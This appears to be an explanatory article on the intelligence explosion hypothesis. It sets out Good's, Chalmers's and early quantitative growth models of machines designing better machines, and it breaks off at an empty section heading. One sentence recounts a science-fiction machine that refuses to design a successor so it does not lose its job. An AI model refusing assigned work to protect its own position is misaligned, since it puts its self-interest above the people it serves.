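# The intelligence explosion: Good's, Chalmers's and Bostrom's arguments and how they have been revised

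## The hypothesis and the terms it uses

The intelligence explosion is the hypothesis that a machine better than people at designing machines could design a better successor, which could design a better one still, and that this sequence would take machine intelligence far beyond the human level in a short time. The statistician I. J. Good gave the idea its name and its best-known form in 1965. The philosopher David Chalmers restated it as an argument with explicit premises in 2010. In 2014 Nick Bostrom, also a philosopher, reframed it in terms of how the effort put into improving a system compares with the system's resistance to improvement. More recently, economists and AI researchers have tried to put numbers on the premises, partly because AI companies now use their own systems for much of the work of building new ones.

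### Good's argument

Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion that left human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Writers often omit this condition. Chalmers (2010), for example, ended his quotation of the passage just before it in *The Singularity*.

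The argument takes up a few lines of a paper nearly sixty pages long. Most of the rest is about the brain, because Good expected the first ultraintelligent machine to contain a very large artificial neural network and thought that a theory of human memory would help people build it. The psychologist Donald Hebb had proposed that a word or a familiar phrase corresponds to a "cell assembly", a large group of neurons that is active as a unit for perhaps half a second. Good added that when an assembly tires and breaks up, smaller and more tightly connected groups within it stay active, typically for about ten seconds. These "subassemblies" help to determine which assembly fires next, and two ideas are associated largely through the subassemblies they share. Good guessed that only a machine with millions of units working in parallel could compete with the brain at this kind of recall, and he expected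 it to learn through reward and punishment, much as a child does.

The explosion argument does not depend on any of this. Good declined to guess what principles later machines would follow, since other machines would have designed them. He thought it more probable than not that an ultraintelligent machine would exist within the twentieth century. That forecast was wrong, but this does not affect his conditional claim that such a machine, once built, would set off an explosion.

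Ord (2026) points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that the conditional claim has a gap, because Good left implicit that the design step repeats, and Chalmers spelled this out. Suppose people build a machine more intelligent than they are. It will be better than they are at designing machines, so it can design one more intelligent than the best that people can design. The first machine is itself something people designed, so it can design one more intelligent than itself. Similar reasoning applies to the successor, and if every machine does what it is capable of, the result is a series of ever more intelligent machines.

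Even if each machine can design a better one, an explosion may not follow, because the improvements may be too small or arrive too slowly. Suppose the first machine scores 100 on some scale and its successors score 150, 175, 187.5 and so on, with each gain half the size of the last. Every machine is better than its maker, but none reaches 200. Or the gains could stay the same size while each takes twice as long to find as the one before. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) make the objection in economic terms, arguing that Good's conclusion may fail if ideas become harder to find, or if the process has to wait for some input that better machines do not supply.

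Good said a little about size and speed, though less than his conclusion requires. The scientist B. V. Bowden had argued on British television in 1962 that a machine only as intelligent as a person would not be worth building, because people can already produce human brains more easily by having children. Good replied that if anyone could build such a machine, doubling the spending would probably produce an ultraintelligent one. This is a guess about the cost of getting from human level to ultraintelligence, and it doesn't address the steps after that.

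He had been bolder about speed a few years earlier. In *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, a lecture that IBM printed, Good (1959) imagined a machine, costing perhaps $100 million, that was good enough to start designing a better one, at which point an "explosion" would clearly occur. He also suspected that no mechanical brain would be really useful until it was near a "critical size". If so, the world would pass very quickly from having no very good machine to having a great many exceedingly good ones. Much of the speed in this version comes from that threshold of usefulness, which is a separate assumption from the claim that machines can design machines. The threshold assumption has held up poorly, because AI systems became useful well before they could match people at everything, and the transition has already been longer than the critical-size idea would suggest. Good would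 have welcomed a longer transition, which he thought would give people a chance to adapt. He favoured work on simulating intelligence with ordinary computers for that reason.

Alan Turing said in 1951, before Good, that he expected machines to overtake people. In *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of early ideas on the subject, Muehlhauser (2012) credits Good's 1959 lecture with the idea that this would happen through machines designing better machines.

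### The feedback loop in present-day AI development

Good imagined a machine designing other machines. Today, AI development is an industrial process. A developer trains a neural network on large quantities of text and other data, which takes a great deal of *compute*, or computing power. Developers also use compute to test research ideas and to run the finished systems. *AI R&D* is all the research and development that produces new systems, including coming up with ideas, writing code, preparing data and overseeing training.

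Progress in AI comes from hardware and software. Better and more numerous chips supply more compute. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) defines software advances broadly, as improvements in data, algorithms, code and the research process itself. The usual measure for much of this is *algorithmic efficiency*, how much a given amount of compute achieves. Cunningham and colleagues define it as the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability, so efficiency doubles when the same result needs half the compute. In their example, the training compute needed to match the skill of GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, at predicting text fell by a factor of about 700 between 2019 and 2026. Efficiency therefore doubled roughly every nine months. GPT-2 is small by current standards, and a single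 benchmark is a narrow basis for a general rate. The estimates of efficiency growth that Cunningham and colleagues collect range from 1.5-fold to tenfold a year, depending on the size of the models and how much of the development process each estimate covers.

In this loop, AI systems add to the effective research workforce as they get better and faster at AI R&D. The larger workforce produces better systems, which enlarge the workforce again. The size of the workforce matters as well as its quality, which Good's argument did not bring out. Chan and colleagues calculate that once AI systems match expert researchers at about today's running costs, a single leading developer's compute could sustain the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, while the leading companies now employ thousands of people.

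Many technologies feed back into their own improvement. Engineers, for example, have long used better chips to run better chip-design tools. Chan and colleagues think AI may differ in the share of the work it could take over. If AI does half of a project instantly and people do the rest at their old pace, the project takes half as long; if AI does 99 per cent of it, the project takes a hundredth of the time. This feedback can also act faster through software than through hardware, because a company can put an improved system to work on research almost at once, while new chips require years of manufacturing and construction. Much recent work therefore concerns a *software intelligence explosion*, which would run on better software alone, with the stock of chips held fixed. Diminishing returns to research, limited compute and data, tasks that are hard to automate, and slow steps such as long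 training runs all work against an explosion.

The loop is commonly called *recursive self-improvement*. Some authors reserve the phrase for a technology that has fully automated its own improvement. Ord uses it much more broadly, which is more convenient. His use covers both a system that modifies its own files and one that helps to build a different system, even while people do almost all the work. It also doesn't imply any particular result, since the gains may accelerate, raise the speed of progress by a fixed multiple, or die out. Good, too, had in mind both machines that improve themselves and machines that design others. In a science-fiction story he knew, a machine refused to design a better one because it did not want to lose its job. Good answered that such a machine could still improve itself beyond recognition by acquiring new equipment.

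### Linear, exponential and hyperbolic growth

Whether the loop leads to an intelligence explosion depends on how much a better AI speeds up the search for the next improvement. Suppose AI becomes twice as capable. If the yearly gain in capability stays the same, growth is linear. If the yearly gain doubles, growth is exponential, with a constant doubling time. If it quadruples, growth is hyperbolic, and each doubling takes half as long as the one before. In the table, all three curves start at 1 and reach 2 after four years.

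| Year | Linear | Exponential | Hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 6 | 2.5 | 2.8 | 4 |
| 7 | 2.75 | 3.4 | 8 |
| 7.5 | 2.9 | 3.7 | 16 |
| 8 | 3 | 4 | no finite value |

At year 2 the hyperbolic curve is the lowest of the three, so an observer with only the early data might well rank the processes in the wrong order. Its successive doublings take four years, two years, one year, six months and so on. These intervals never add up to more than eight years, so under the equation, infinitely many doublings occur before year 8. Mathematicians call such a point a singularity, and Ord calls any growth that reaches one *singular*. Growth can be faster than exponential without being singular, and this distinction matters a good deal for AI.

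Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects a real system to reach infinity. People who use these equations expect some limit to take effect before the critical date, just as exponential growth often turns out to be the early part of an S-shaped curve. On this reading, a hyperbola is a good model if it fits a substantial part of the path better than equally simple alternatives, and the model must break down by the date at which it reaches infinity.

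World population is a case where this has already happened, and the critical date has only just passed. In 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a hyperbola to nearly two thousand years of population estimates and found that it went to infinity in late 2026, on a day they gave as Friday 13 November. Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, reports that the exact day was a joke, since it was von Foerster's birthday, and that the real margin of error was five and a half years either way. *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene* (2025) describes the fit as excellent for the years from 400 to 1958 and dates the visible divergence from real population figures to the late 1970s. *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* (2025), which uses data up to 2023, confirms the past hyperbolic pattern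 but expects a peak around 2030 instead of the infinity the formula predicts. The curve had held for some fifteen centuries but was visibly failing within about twenty years of its publication, so even real hyperbolic growth in the past can be a poor guide to how much more will follow.

### "Singularity" and "intelligence explosion"

The mathematical term "singularity" has become a popular name for the whole subject, largely through the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, and has picked up several meanings. Chalmers distinguishes three. The loose sense is ever more rapid technological change with unpredictable consequences. The strict sense is a point at which speed and intelligence go to infinity, as the hyperbolic column does at year 8. Chalmers regards a third sense, between these two, as the core one. It is an intelligence explosion through Good's mechanism, even if the machines don't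 also get faster and nothing becomes infinite.

Confusing these senses makes the hypothesis look easier to refute than it is. Physics very probably rules out the strict singularity, and Chalmers accepted this. But he replied that the human brain is unlikely to be anywhere near the physical limits, so speed and intelligence might still go far beyond human capacity in a relatively short time, even if neither can become infinite.

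"Intelligence explosion" is less ambiguous, but authors do not all define it alike. Good describes an outcome, human intelligence left far behind, and a cause, machines that design better machines, but he gives no rate. Chan and colleagues define the explosion by its rate, as a dramatic AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of AI progress into months or less. Cunningham and colleagues define it by the shape of the growth curve, in which AI capabilities "go to infinity in finite time". In 2010, Chalmers complained that academics had mostly ignored the idea, but Chan's co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the pioneers of neural networks, along with researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic.

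The same events can count as an explosion on one definition and not on another. If AI progress ran at twenty times its present speed for six months and then dropped back, ten years of progress would take half a year. That would meet Chan and colleagues' definition, but not Cunningham and colleagues', because nothing would have gone to infinity. Whether it met Good's would depend on how far past people that progress had carried the machines. If AI systems instead helped to design their successors and moved far beyond human ability at a steady pace over a century, they would leave human intelligence behind by the route Good described, but without any acceleration.

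Cunningham and colleagues also define a weaker condition than their explosion, *self-sustaining acceleration*, in which AI systems are enough to make AI progress speed up without any growth in outside inputs such as human labour and training compute. For most purposes, this is the more useful term. They distinguish it from *automatability*, the point at which AI can make technical improvements as good as those of human researchers at the same cost. A company could reach that point and still see progress slow down if each improvement became hard enough to find.

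From here on, "intelligence explosion" means a rapid rise in machine intelligence far beyond the human level, driven by AI systems that help to build more capable successors. This definition keeps Good's outcome and cause, and states the speed that he only implied with the word "explosion". It does not require intelligence to become infinite or people to have stopped contributing to AI development. Authors differ widely on how fast a rise must be to count as rapid. Chalmers argued only for a timescale of decades, while Chan and colleagues have months in mind.

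## Early models: faster machines that design faster machines

Most of the first quantitative models of Good's feedback loop described machines that think faster, or that get cheaper and therefore more numerous, rather than machines that become more intelligent. Speed and cost were easier to measure than intelligence, and both had been improving steadily for decades.

### Speed, numbers and intelligence

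A group of AIs doing research could get more done if each one thought better, if each one thought faster, or if there were more of them. Chalmers calls a runaway improvement in how well they think an intelligence explosion, and a runaway increase in how fast they think a "speed explosion". In a footnote he adds a "population explosion", a rapid increase in the number of artificial researchers.

He holds that the first two are logically independent. Machines could become cleverer while each took as long to design as the last, or they could run ever faster without thinking any better. Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, doubted that speed alone would achieve much, and asked whether a dog's mind that ran fast enough to live a thousand years would reach any human insight. He called a speeded-up human mind "weakly superhuman" and a qualitatively better one "strongly superhuman".

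But the two work well together. Suppose that a machine needs two subjective years (the amount of thinking a person does in two years) to design a successor that is 10 per cent more intelligent. At a constant speed, intelligence would take about fifteen years to double. In Chalmers's example each successor is also twice as fast, so each step takes half as long as the one before, and an endless series of 10 per cent gains fits into four calendar years.

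Extra computing speed doesn't turn into ability at any fixed rate, so a model of speed can't simply be read as a model of intelligence. According to a blog post from CITP, Princeton's centre for technology policy, the ratings of chess programs rose in a nearly straight line for over thirty years while the computing power behind them grew exponentially. The rating scale explains part of this difference, because every extra 100 points multiplies a player's odds of winning by about 1.8.

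Increasing the number of machines can have large effects on its own. Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, describes a 1998 model by the economist Robin Hanson in which machines become cheap enough to replace human workers. The economy then grows at least ten times faster than today and doubles in months, partly because factories can build machines on demand, whereas human workers take years to grow up. Hanson got this result without assuming that faster economic growth also speeds up technical progress.

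### A series that ends after four years

The best-known version of the speed explosion comes from a 1996 essay, *Staring into the Singularity*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who later became a leading writer on the risks of AI. Computing speed had been doubling about every two years while people did the research. Suppose that machines as capable as those people take over, and that each doubling still takes two years of work, now measured in the machines' own time. The first doubling takes two years. The machines are then twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. This is hyperbolic growth again, and the total time, 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + …, approaches four years.

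This assumes that each doubling takes the same amount of work, that there is no wait for factories to build the new chips, and that speed has no physical limit. The table shows how the series changes when one of these assumptions fails.

| Change to the assumptions | Length of successive doublings (years) | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2, 1, 0.5, 0.25 | Limit at 4 years |
| Each doubling needs 1.5 times the work of the last | 2, 1.5, 1.13, 0.84 | Limit at 8 years |
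| Each needs twice the work | 2, 2, 2, 2 | Exponential growth, no limit |
| Each needs three times the work | 2, 3, 4.5, 6.75 | Growth slows down |
| Each new chip takes six months to manufacture | 2.5, 1.5, 1, 0.75 | Doubling time settles at six months |
| Speed can rise only a million-fold | 2, 1, 0.5, 0.25 | Growth stops after 20 doublings |

The physical limit matters least, because nearly everything in the original scenario would still happen. Twenty doublings would be complete about two minutes before the four-year mark. A manufacturing delay prevents speed from becoming infinite at four years, but growth is still very fast, with a thousandfold speed-up in about nine years. Rising difficulty is the most serious problem, because it can turn the acceleration into a slowdown. Each doubling takes less time than the last only if the work it requires grows more slowly than the speed of the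 researchers.

Critics challenged this assumption at once. Hanson (1996), replying to Yudkowsky on the Extropians mailing list, an early forum for these ideas, objected that computer power is not the same as smartness, and that Yudkowsky had given no argument for a doubling every two subjective years. Kitchen (1996) explained on the same list why the past record does not provide one. Better computers were already helping engineers design the next ones, and there were also many more engineers than before. So two calendar years in the 1990s involved much more design work than two in the 1960s. If all that extra work was needed to keep the doubling time constant, each doubling was getting harder. Kitchen expected intelligent machines to produce a similar curve, perhaps with a shorter but still constant doubling time.

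Yudkowsky (1998) conceded most of the point in a message headed *Singularity: The Moore's Law Argument*. He wrote that he had meant the series to illustrate positive feedback, that it did not describe a plausible situation, and that nothing justified assuming the doublings would go on for ever. He still thought the series understated the case in one respect, because it left out any increase in intelligence. Ten years later, in *Sustained Strong Recursion*, he imagined giving Intel's chip engineers computers from a decade in the future, and doubted that chips would then improve ten times as fast. This test is weaker than it looks, because it speeds up only the engineers' tools, not the engineers themselves.

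### Solomonoff's equations

Chalmers traces the speed explosion to the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff, but Solomonoff's model is different. *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (Solomonoff, 1985) starts from the price of computing. The computing power a dollar could buy was doubling about every four years, and Solomonoff assumed that the rate of improvement was proportional to the number of computer scientists. Once a machine could do a computer scientist's job, money could buy more such machines, and their work would make the next ones cheaper. The first would be expensive to train, but what it had learned could be copied into a second at very little cost.

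Let c be the size of the research community, people and machines together, with the human community counted as 1. Let x be the computing power that a dollar buys, also 1 at the start, and R the yearly spending on machine researchers. Then

dc/dt = Rx

d(ln x)/dt = Ac

According to the first equation, the community grows faster when there is more money or when the money buys more. The second makes the percentage growth of computing power per dollar proportional to the size of the community. Setting A to (ln 2)/4, or about 0.173, gives the usual four-year doubling when c is 1, and a community twice as large gets a doubling in two years. Combining the equations eliminates x:

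dc/dt = A(c² − 1)/2 + R

Because of the squared term, c reaches infinity in a finite time for any positive R. If R is 1, a year's spending at the starting price buys machines equal to the whole human community, and Solomonoff calculated that c would reach infinity in 4.62 years. With a tenth of that spending it would take 11.11 years, and with a hundredth 21.51 years, which is less than five times as long as when R is 1.

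No researcher becomes more intelligent in these equations, so the model is closer to a population explosion than to an intelligence explosion. It also shares the assumptions behind Yudkowsky's series: A is constant, so improvements never get harder to find; machines start work as soon as someone pays for them; and the price of computing can fall without limit. Solomonoff thought the continued fall in price was the critical part. Past price falls had depended on a succession of radically new technologies, from vacuum tubes to integrated circuits, and he admitted that beyond the next few, he had only faith based on past performance that more would follow. He took the infinity as a sign that the equations would break down, and expected the community to grow at least a hundredfold in the eleven years of his middle case.

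In an afterthought he suggested that this might be too cautious. Two scientists can share ideas only through speech and writing, while the parts of one large machine could have full access to each other, so a machine with ten times the capacity might do far more than ten times the science. In later models, economists usually assume the opposite, that doubling the number of researchers less than doubles their output.

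### How much feedback is enough

Vinge gave the argument in words. Computer hardware had improved along a very steady curve, and "based largely on this trend" he expected greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years. He thought it might come from AI, large computer networks, close links between people and computers, or biology. The feedback loop would then begin, with each step taking less time than the last. He compared the change to the arrival of human thought, which solves many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection because people can try things out in their heads rather than in the world. The comparison supports the idea that a new kind of mind can bring one enormous jump in speed, but it gives less support to the idea that such jumps would repeat.

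The roboticist Hans Moravec turned this into equations in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (1999). He first assumed that computer speed grows exponentially with knowledge, because independent inventions multiply each other's effects. For example, a better algorithm, a better chip layout and a smaller transistor might each double the speed the other two achieve. If computers produce all new knowledge, at a rate proportional to their speed, both knowledge and speed become infinite in finite time. Moravec thought the exponential link between knowledge and speed was too optimistic, because new knowledge often makes old knowledge obsolete, and searching through more of it takes more computing. But when he weakened the link, he found the infinity surprisingly hard to eliminate.

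*SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (Moravec, 2003) sets the rate of growth equal to the current level raised to some power p. Growth is exponential if p is 1, but if p is even slightly higher there is a singularity, though it may be a long way off. The table shows this as a series of doublings like Yudkowsky's, which is the case where p is 2. The first doubling takes two years in every case.

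| Power p | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 4 years |
| 1.5 | 71% | 7 years |
| 1.1 | 93% | 30 years |
| 1.01 | 99.3% | 290 years |
| 1 | 100% | never |

A speed-up of 7 per cent per doubling is therefore enough to bring the limit within thirty years. The bottom rows also show that whether a model contains an infinity can make little difference. After thirty years, the curve with p at 1.01 has doubled about sixteen times and the plain exponential fifteen times, and nobody could detect that difference in real data.

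The inventor Ray Kurzweil expected growth to be very fast but never infinite. Under his "law of accelerating returns", each stage of technology provides the tools for the next, which gives exponential growth, and its success attracts more resources, which makes the growth rate itself rise exponentially. In a discussion with Vinge and Moravec that Sandberg quotes, Kurzweil said he saw no theoretical reason for p to be above 1. He argued that the value of a network to each user grows only with the logarithm of its size, so a network of n people is worth about n × log n. Moravec had found that feedback of this strength produces growth that is faster than any exponential but never reaches infinity. Kurzweil also thought infinite information so unlikely that he tentatively ruled out anything faster.

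Sandberg questions Kurzweil's assumption that resources grow on a fixed schedule, regardless of technological progress. Better technology makes the economy richer, which pays for more computing, and Sandberg argues that any such feedback would bring the infinity back. This claim is slightly too strong, since logarithmic feedback would not. His objection still shows that Kurzweil's finite result depends on how strongly knowledge feeds back into resources, which Kurzweil had not measured.

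In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, published on his website, Kurzweil wrote that the rate of progress doubles every decade, so a century's worth of progress, measured at today's rate, would take only 25 years. This rough figure is right if the rate doubles abruptly at the start of each decade, including the first. If the rate rises smoothly from today's level, the answer is about 30 years.

Sandberg's most solid finding from these models is that even small increasing returns can produce radical growth. He also found a "notable lack" of models of how an intelligence explosion could occur, and judged this perhaps the most important and hardest problem in the field. The problem is still largely open. Ord makes the same complaint about the economic models of the 2020s, which describe a growing supply of AI labour at a fixed level of ability. He suggests treating them as a lower bound, since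 AI systems could also work on becoming more intelligent.

### The predicted dates

Several of these authors gave dates, some of which have now passed.

| Author | Prediction | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Good, 1965 | Ultraintelligent machine probably before 2001 | Wrong |
| Solomonoff, 1985 | Hardware to match all computer scientists for $100 million by about 2025, and the "infinity point" some 11 years later | Second date not reached |
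| Vinge, 1993 | Greater-than-human intelligence, with surprise if before 2005 or after 2030 | Still open |
| Yudkowsky, 1996 | Singularity in 2021 | Wrong |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | Human-level AI by 2030 | Still open |

Solomonoff based his dates on calculations about hardware. He was much less sure about software, and estimated that a general theory of problem solving, which he saw as the main bottleneck, would take anywhere from 1 to 50 years. He expected machines that could read almost any English text five or ten years after that. Language models can now do this, though they were developed without such a theory.

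Yudkowsky's date of 2021 is the clearest case of extrapolation from hardware. He derived it from then-current computing speeds, their doubling time and an estimate of the brain's processing power, in an essay passage that Papworth (2005) copied in *Eliezer S. Yudkowsky and Singularity*. The estimate of the brain's power was very uncertain. Vinge reports that at a 1992 workshop some participants put the largest computers within a factor of a thousand of the brain, while others thought the factor might be as large as ten billion. If computing speed doubles every two years, a thousandfold gap takes about 20 years to close and a ten-billionfold gap about 66.

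Even a correct estimate would have given only the date when the hardware was powerful enough. Someone would still have had to write the software, and Chalmers argued in 2010 that software was the bigger obstacle. Vinge had allowed for this. He expected writing the software to be tricky, with many false starts, and to succeed only after hardware had substantially overtaken the brain.

Yudkowsky's missed date, like Good's, does not refute the conditional claim, because in 2021 machines could not yet do the research and his four years had not begun. The miss is strong evidence against predicting the arrival of AI from a hardware curve, but almost no evidence about what happens afterwards. The history of chip design is more relevant to that. Computers helped to design better computers for decades without any clear fall in the doubling time, which counts against the assumption that each doubling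 takes the same amount of work. But people, whose speed did not double, were still doing the parts of the job that computers could not.

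## Chalmers's argument in three premises

The early models assumed that machines able to do research would exist, and worked out how fast they would multiply or speed up. In 2010 Chalmers asked instead what someone must believe to accept that intelligence itself will explode. He set speed aside by stipulating that a machine that merely runs faster has not become more intelligent. He then broke Good's short argument into premises so that anyone who rejected the conclusion would have to say which premise was false.

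He defined three levels. *AI* is artificial intelligence at least as intelligent as an average person. *AI+* is more intelligent than the most intelligent person. *AI++*, or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse. With his time limits written in, the argument is:

1. There will be AI within centuries.
2. If there is AI, AI+ will follow within decades.
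3. If there is AI+, AI++ will follow within decades.
4. So there will be AI++ within centuries, allowing perhaps one century more than in line 1.

Every line also includes the words "absent defeaters". Chalmers calls line 1 the equivalence premise, line 2 the extension premise and line 3 the amplification premise.

Chalmers deliberately made the time limits generous. He thought "within years" would be reasonable for the later steps, but "within decades" was easier to defend and still interesting. In 2010 he put the probability of human-level AI before 2100 at somewhat over one half, but he gave no probability for the explosion itself. He said he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades.

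### What counts as a defeater

The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci, who heard Chalmers give the argument as a talk, took "absent defeaters" to mean absent anything that might get in the way. On that reading, the phrase would make any prediction safe. In the same piece, published by IEET, an institute for the ethics of technology, Pigliucci also complained that Chalmers had refused to define AI, AI+ and AI++.

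Chalmers defines all three in the 2010 paper, and his definition of a defeater is much narrower than Pigliucci supposed. A defeater stops an intelligent system, human or artificial, from using its existing ability to create intelligent systems. A nuclear war, a ban or a lack of interest could do this. If AI+ systems tried hard to design better successors but could not, or found only smaller and smaller improvements, the conclusion would be false even though no defeater had occurred. Chalmers points out that if "defeater" meant anything that prevents an explosion, the conclusion would be nearly trivial.

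In a footnote, Chalmers concedes that a shortage of resources might count either as an unfavourable circumstance, which is a defeater, or as a sign that the capacity was never there. He says this will not matter much for his purposes, but it matters more for forecasting. If AI systems know how to build better ones but lack the chips to do it, his conclusion may still hold, because the shortage can count as a defeater, even though no explosion takes place.

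### The equivalence premise

Chalmers expects AI mainly because he thinks people could emulate a human brain, which means simulating its internal processes closely enough to reproduce roughly how it behaves. His argument has three steps. First, the human brain is a machine, in the sense of a complex system whose parts interact according to laws. Second, people will be able to emulate it before long. Third, an emulated human brain would be AI.

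The emulation step depends on the claim that a simulation can follow physical processes as closely as anyone likes and on the steady progress of biology. In his 2012 reply to critics, Chalmers guessed that simulating individual brain cells and their connections would take until about the end of this century. He allowed another century for whatever else matters inside neurons and in the brain's overall organisation, and one more for the body and its surroundings. Because of these "seat-of-the-pants estimates", as he called them, he wanted centuries for this premise when other advocates spoke of decades.

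Philosophers had been attacking arguments of this kind for fifty years. J. R. Lucas appealed to Gödel's theorem, which shows that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic leaves some truths unproved. He argued that people can see such truths and are therefore more sophisticated than any machine. The physicist Roger Penrose and the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus held that no computational machine could emulate human thinking. Chalmers believes these objections fail, but he says he can grant them because his argument doesn't require an AI to be a conventional computer, or to compute at all. Penrose thinks the brain uses quantum processes that no algorithm can reproduce. If so, engineers could try to build a device that uses them too. Dreyfus denied that the brain works by following symbolic rules, but it could still work like a neural network. Nearly all the AI progress of the past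 fifteen years has come from neural networks, so Dreyfus's objection, even if correct, would not apply to the systems behind that progress.

John Searle and Ned Block raised a different worry about whether a system could behave just like a person and still have no mind or understanding. Chalmers avoids this dispute by stipulating that, for this argument, intelligence is measured only by what a system does and would do in other circumstances. A machine with apparently superintelligent outputs would transform the world whether or not it understood anything. Under this stipulation, much of today's dispute over whether language models "really" understand is also irrelevant to the argument.

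The remaining objection is that something non-physical helps to drive the brain. Chalmers is sympathetic to some forms of dualism about consciousness. The objection needs a strong form, in which the non-physical part changes behaviour in ways that nobody could reproduce artificially. He sees little evidence for this but considers the question open.

He also argued from evolution, which produced human-level intelligence mechanically and without foresight. People have foresight, so they should be able to produce it too, and much faster.

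Shulman and Bostrom's *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (2012) showed that this inference is less secure than it looks. Suppose that intelligence is so hard to evolve that it appears on only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ of the planets with life. Anyone able to wonder how hard it was would still live on a planet where it had appeared. The fact that people evolved may therefore, on its own, be little evidence of how hard it was. How much evidence it provides depends on unsettled questions about how observers should reason from their own existence. This problem does not affect some other evidence, such as signs of intelligence in octopuses, which evolved it separately from mammals. Shulman and Bostrom concluded that the evolutionary record should raise confidence in human-level AI but does not rule out intelligence being exceedingly hard to evolve.

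Shulman and Bostrom also estimated how much computing power it would take to rerun evolution on a computer. Simulating a billion years of nervous systems in one year would take between 10³¹ and 10⁴⁴ operations per second. The fastest supercomputer at the time ran at 10¹⁶. If speeds kept rising at the rate of ordinary computers, they would increase by a factor of about 10¹⁵ in a century, just enough to reach the bottom of the range. A well-designed search would be much more efficient than natural evolution, but Shulman and Bostrom could not say whether it would reduce the computation needed by a factor of 10⁵ or 10²⁵. Chalmers accepted that these doubts were serious enough to give the evolutionary argument a secondary role.

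Developers eventually built systems that perform at human level on many tasks by training neural networks on human writing, without emulating a brain or rerunning evolution. This was a version of the machine-learning route that Chalmers had listed as a possibility. In *Are you a ‘PHILOSOPHICAL ZOMBIE’?* (Hayes and Chalmers 2026), an episode of the journalist Chris Hayes's podcast, Chalmers said that progress had been much faster than he expected and that AI was already at least as good as an average person at mathematics, coding, writing and even philosophy, though maybe not yet as good as the best people.

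Whether that amounts to AI in his sense depends on how one weighs an uneven set of abilities. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) scored the AI systems of October 2025 on tests drawn from a leading psychological theory of human abilities, and found that they could solve only about half of them, although many were easy for people. Their successors are considerably stronger. In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a 2026 commentary in *Nature*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues write that "by reasonable standards" generally intelligent artificial systems now exist (quoted in Daily Nous, *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*). Since Chalmers asked only for average human intelligence, judged by behaviour, the equivalence premise is either already true or close to it, and critics of the argument now have more to gain from attacking the later premises.

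### The extension premise

Chalmers argues that whether AI leads to AI+ depends on how people create the AI. He calls a method *extendible* if people can easily improve it so that it yields more intelligent systems. If people create AI by an extendible method, they will soon be able to extend the method, and the result will be AI+. Given this definition, the only open question is whether the method will be extendible.

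Some methods of creating human-level intelligence cannot easily be extended to create greater intelligence. Biological reproduction creates human-level intelligence every day, but if people have better sex, "it does not follow that our babies will be geniuses". Brain emulation has a similar limitation, because past a certain point, emulating an ordinary brain more accurately does not make it more intelligent. Emulation might still help indirectly, because emulated researchers could run on fast hardware and experimenters could modify the copies.

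Machine learning looks much more promising, because if a learning algorithm produces AI, people can improve the algorithm or train it for longer. Chalmers thought the same of direct programming and artificial evolution, though he doubted that anyone would reach AI by programming it directly. He also considered improving human brains with drugs, genetics or implants, but suspected that biology would limit this to a first stage at best.

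A critic could reject the premise by arguing that human intelligence is at or near a peak, or that people happen to be able to create intelligence only up to their own level. Chalmers found neither very plausible, because each requires a coincidence.

Developments since then fit Chalmers's account of machine learning well. The neural networks that began to outperform other methods in 2012 used an existing basic design. The big difference, as Chalmers explained to Hayes, was computing power. Developers have kept enlarging networks and training them with more data and compute, which is called *scaling*. They have also added *post-training*, further training after a model has learned to predict text. For ChatGPT, released in late 2022, this included rewarding answers that people rated highly. More recently, developers have rewarded models for getting mathematics and coding problems right. Developers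 have now extended the method in both of the ways Chalmers suggested, by extending the training through scaling and by changing how the model learns through post-training.

But AI+ has to be better than the best people, and there is no obvious reason why a model that only imitates human writing would surpass its sources. Post-training on problems with checkable answers can help, because it rewards a correct solution even if no person ever wrote one like it. This method is harder to use where nobody can check the answer easily. AI may therefore exceed the best people at mathematics well before it does so at running a laboratory, for example, which would satisfy the premise for some abilities and not for others.

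Another limitation is that a method can be extendible in principle but eventually require too many resources to extend. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, notes that the standard scaling laws relate a model's prediction error to its inputs by a power law. If ten times the compute cuts the error by 10%, the next 10% cut requires another tenfold increase. This is a bigger problem for the amplification premise than for the extension premise, which only requires going the relatively short distance from average human ability to the top of the human range.

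The Astral Codex Ten blog post *My AI Opinions* estimates how long a similar advance would take, from AI that can do 90 per cent of knowledge-work jobs to AI clearly smarter than the greatest human geniuses in 90 per cent of fields. It gives an even chance of less than four years and a one-in-four chance of ten years or more. The reasoning is that in many fields AI went from below a child's level to an expert's in a few years, and that the remaining gap is smaller. These are one writer's odds, and they start from a higher level than Chalmers's average person, but most of the probability falls well within his "decades".

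### The amplification premise

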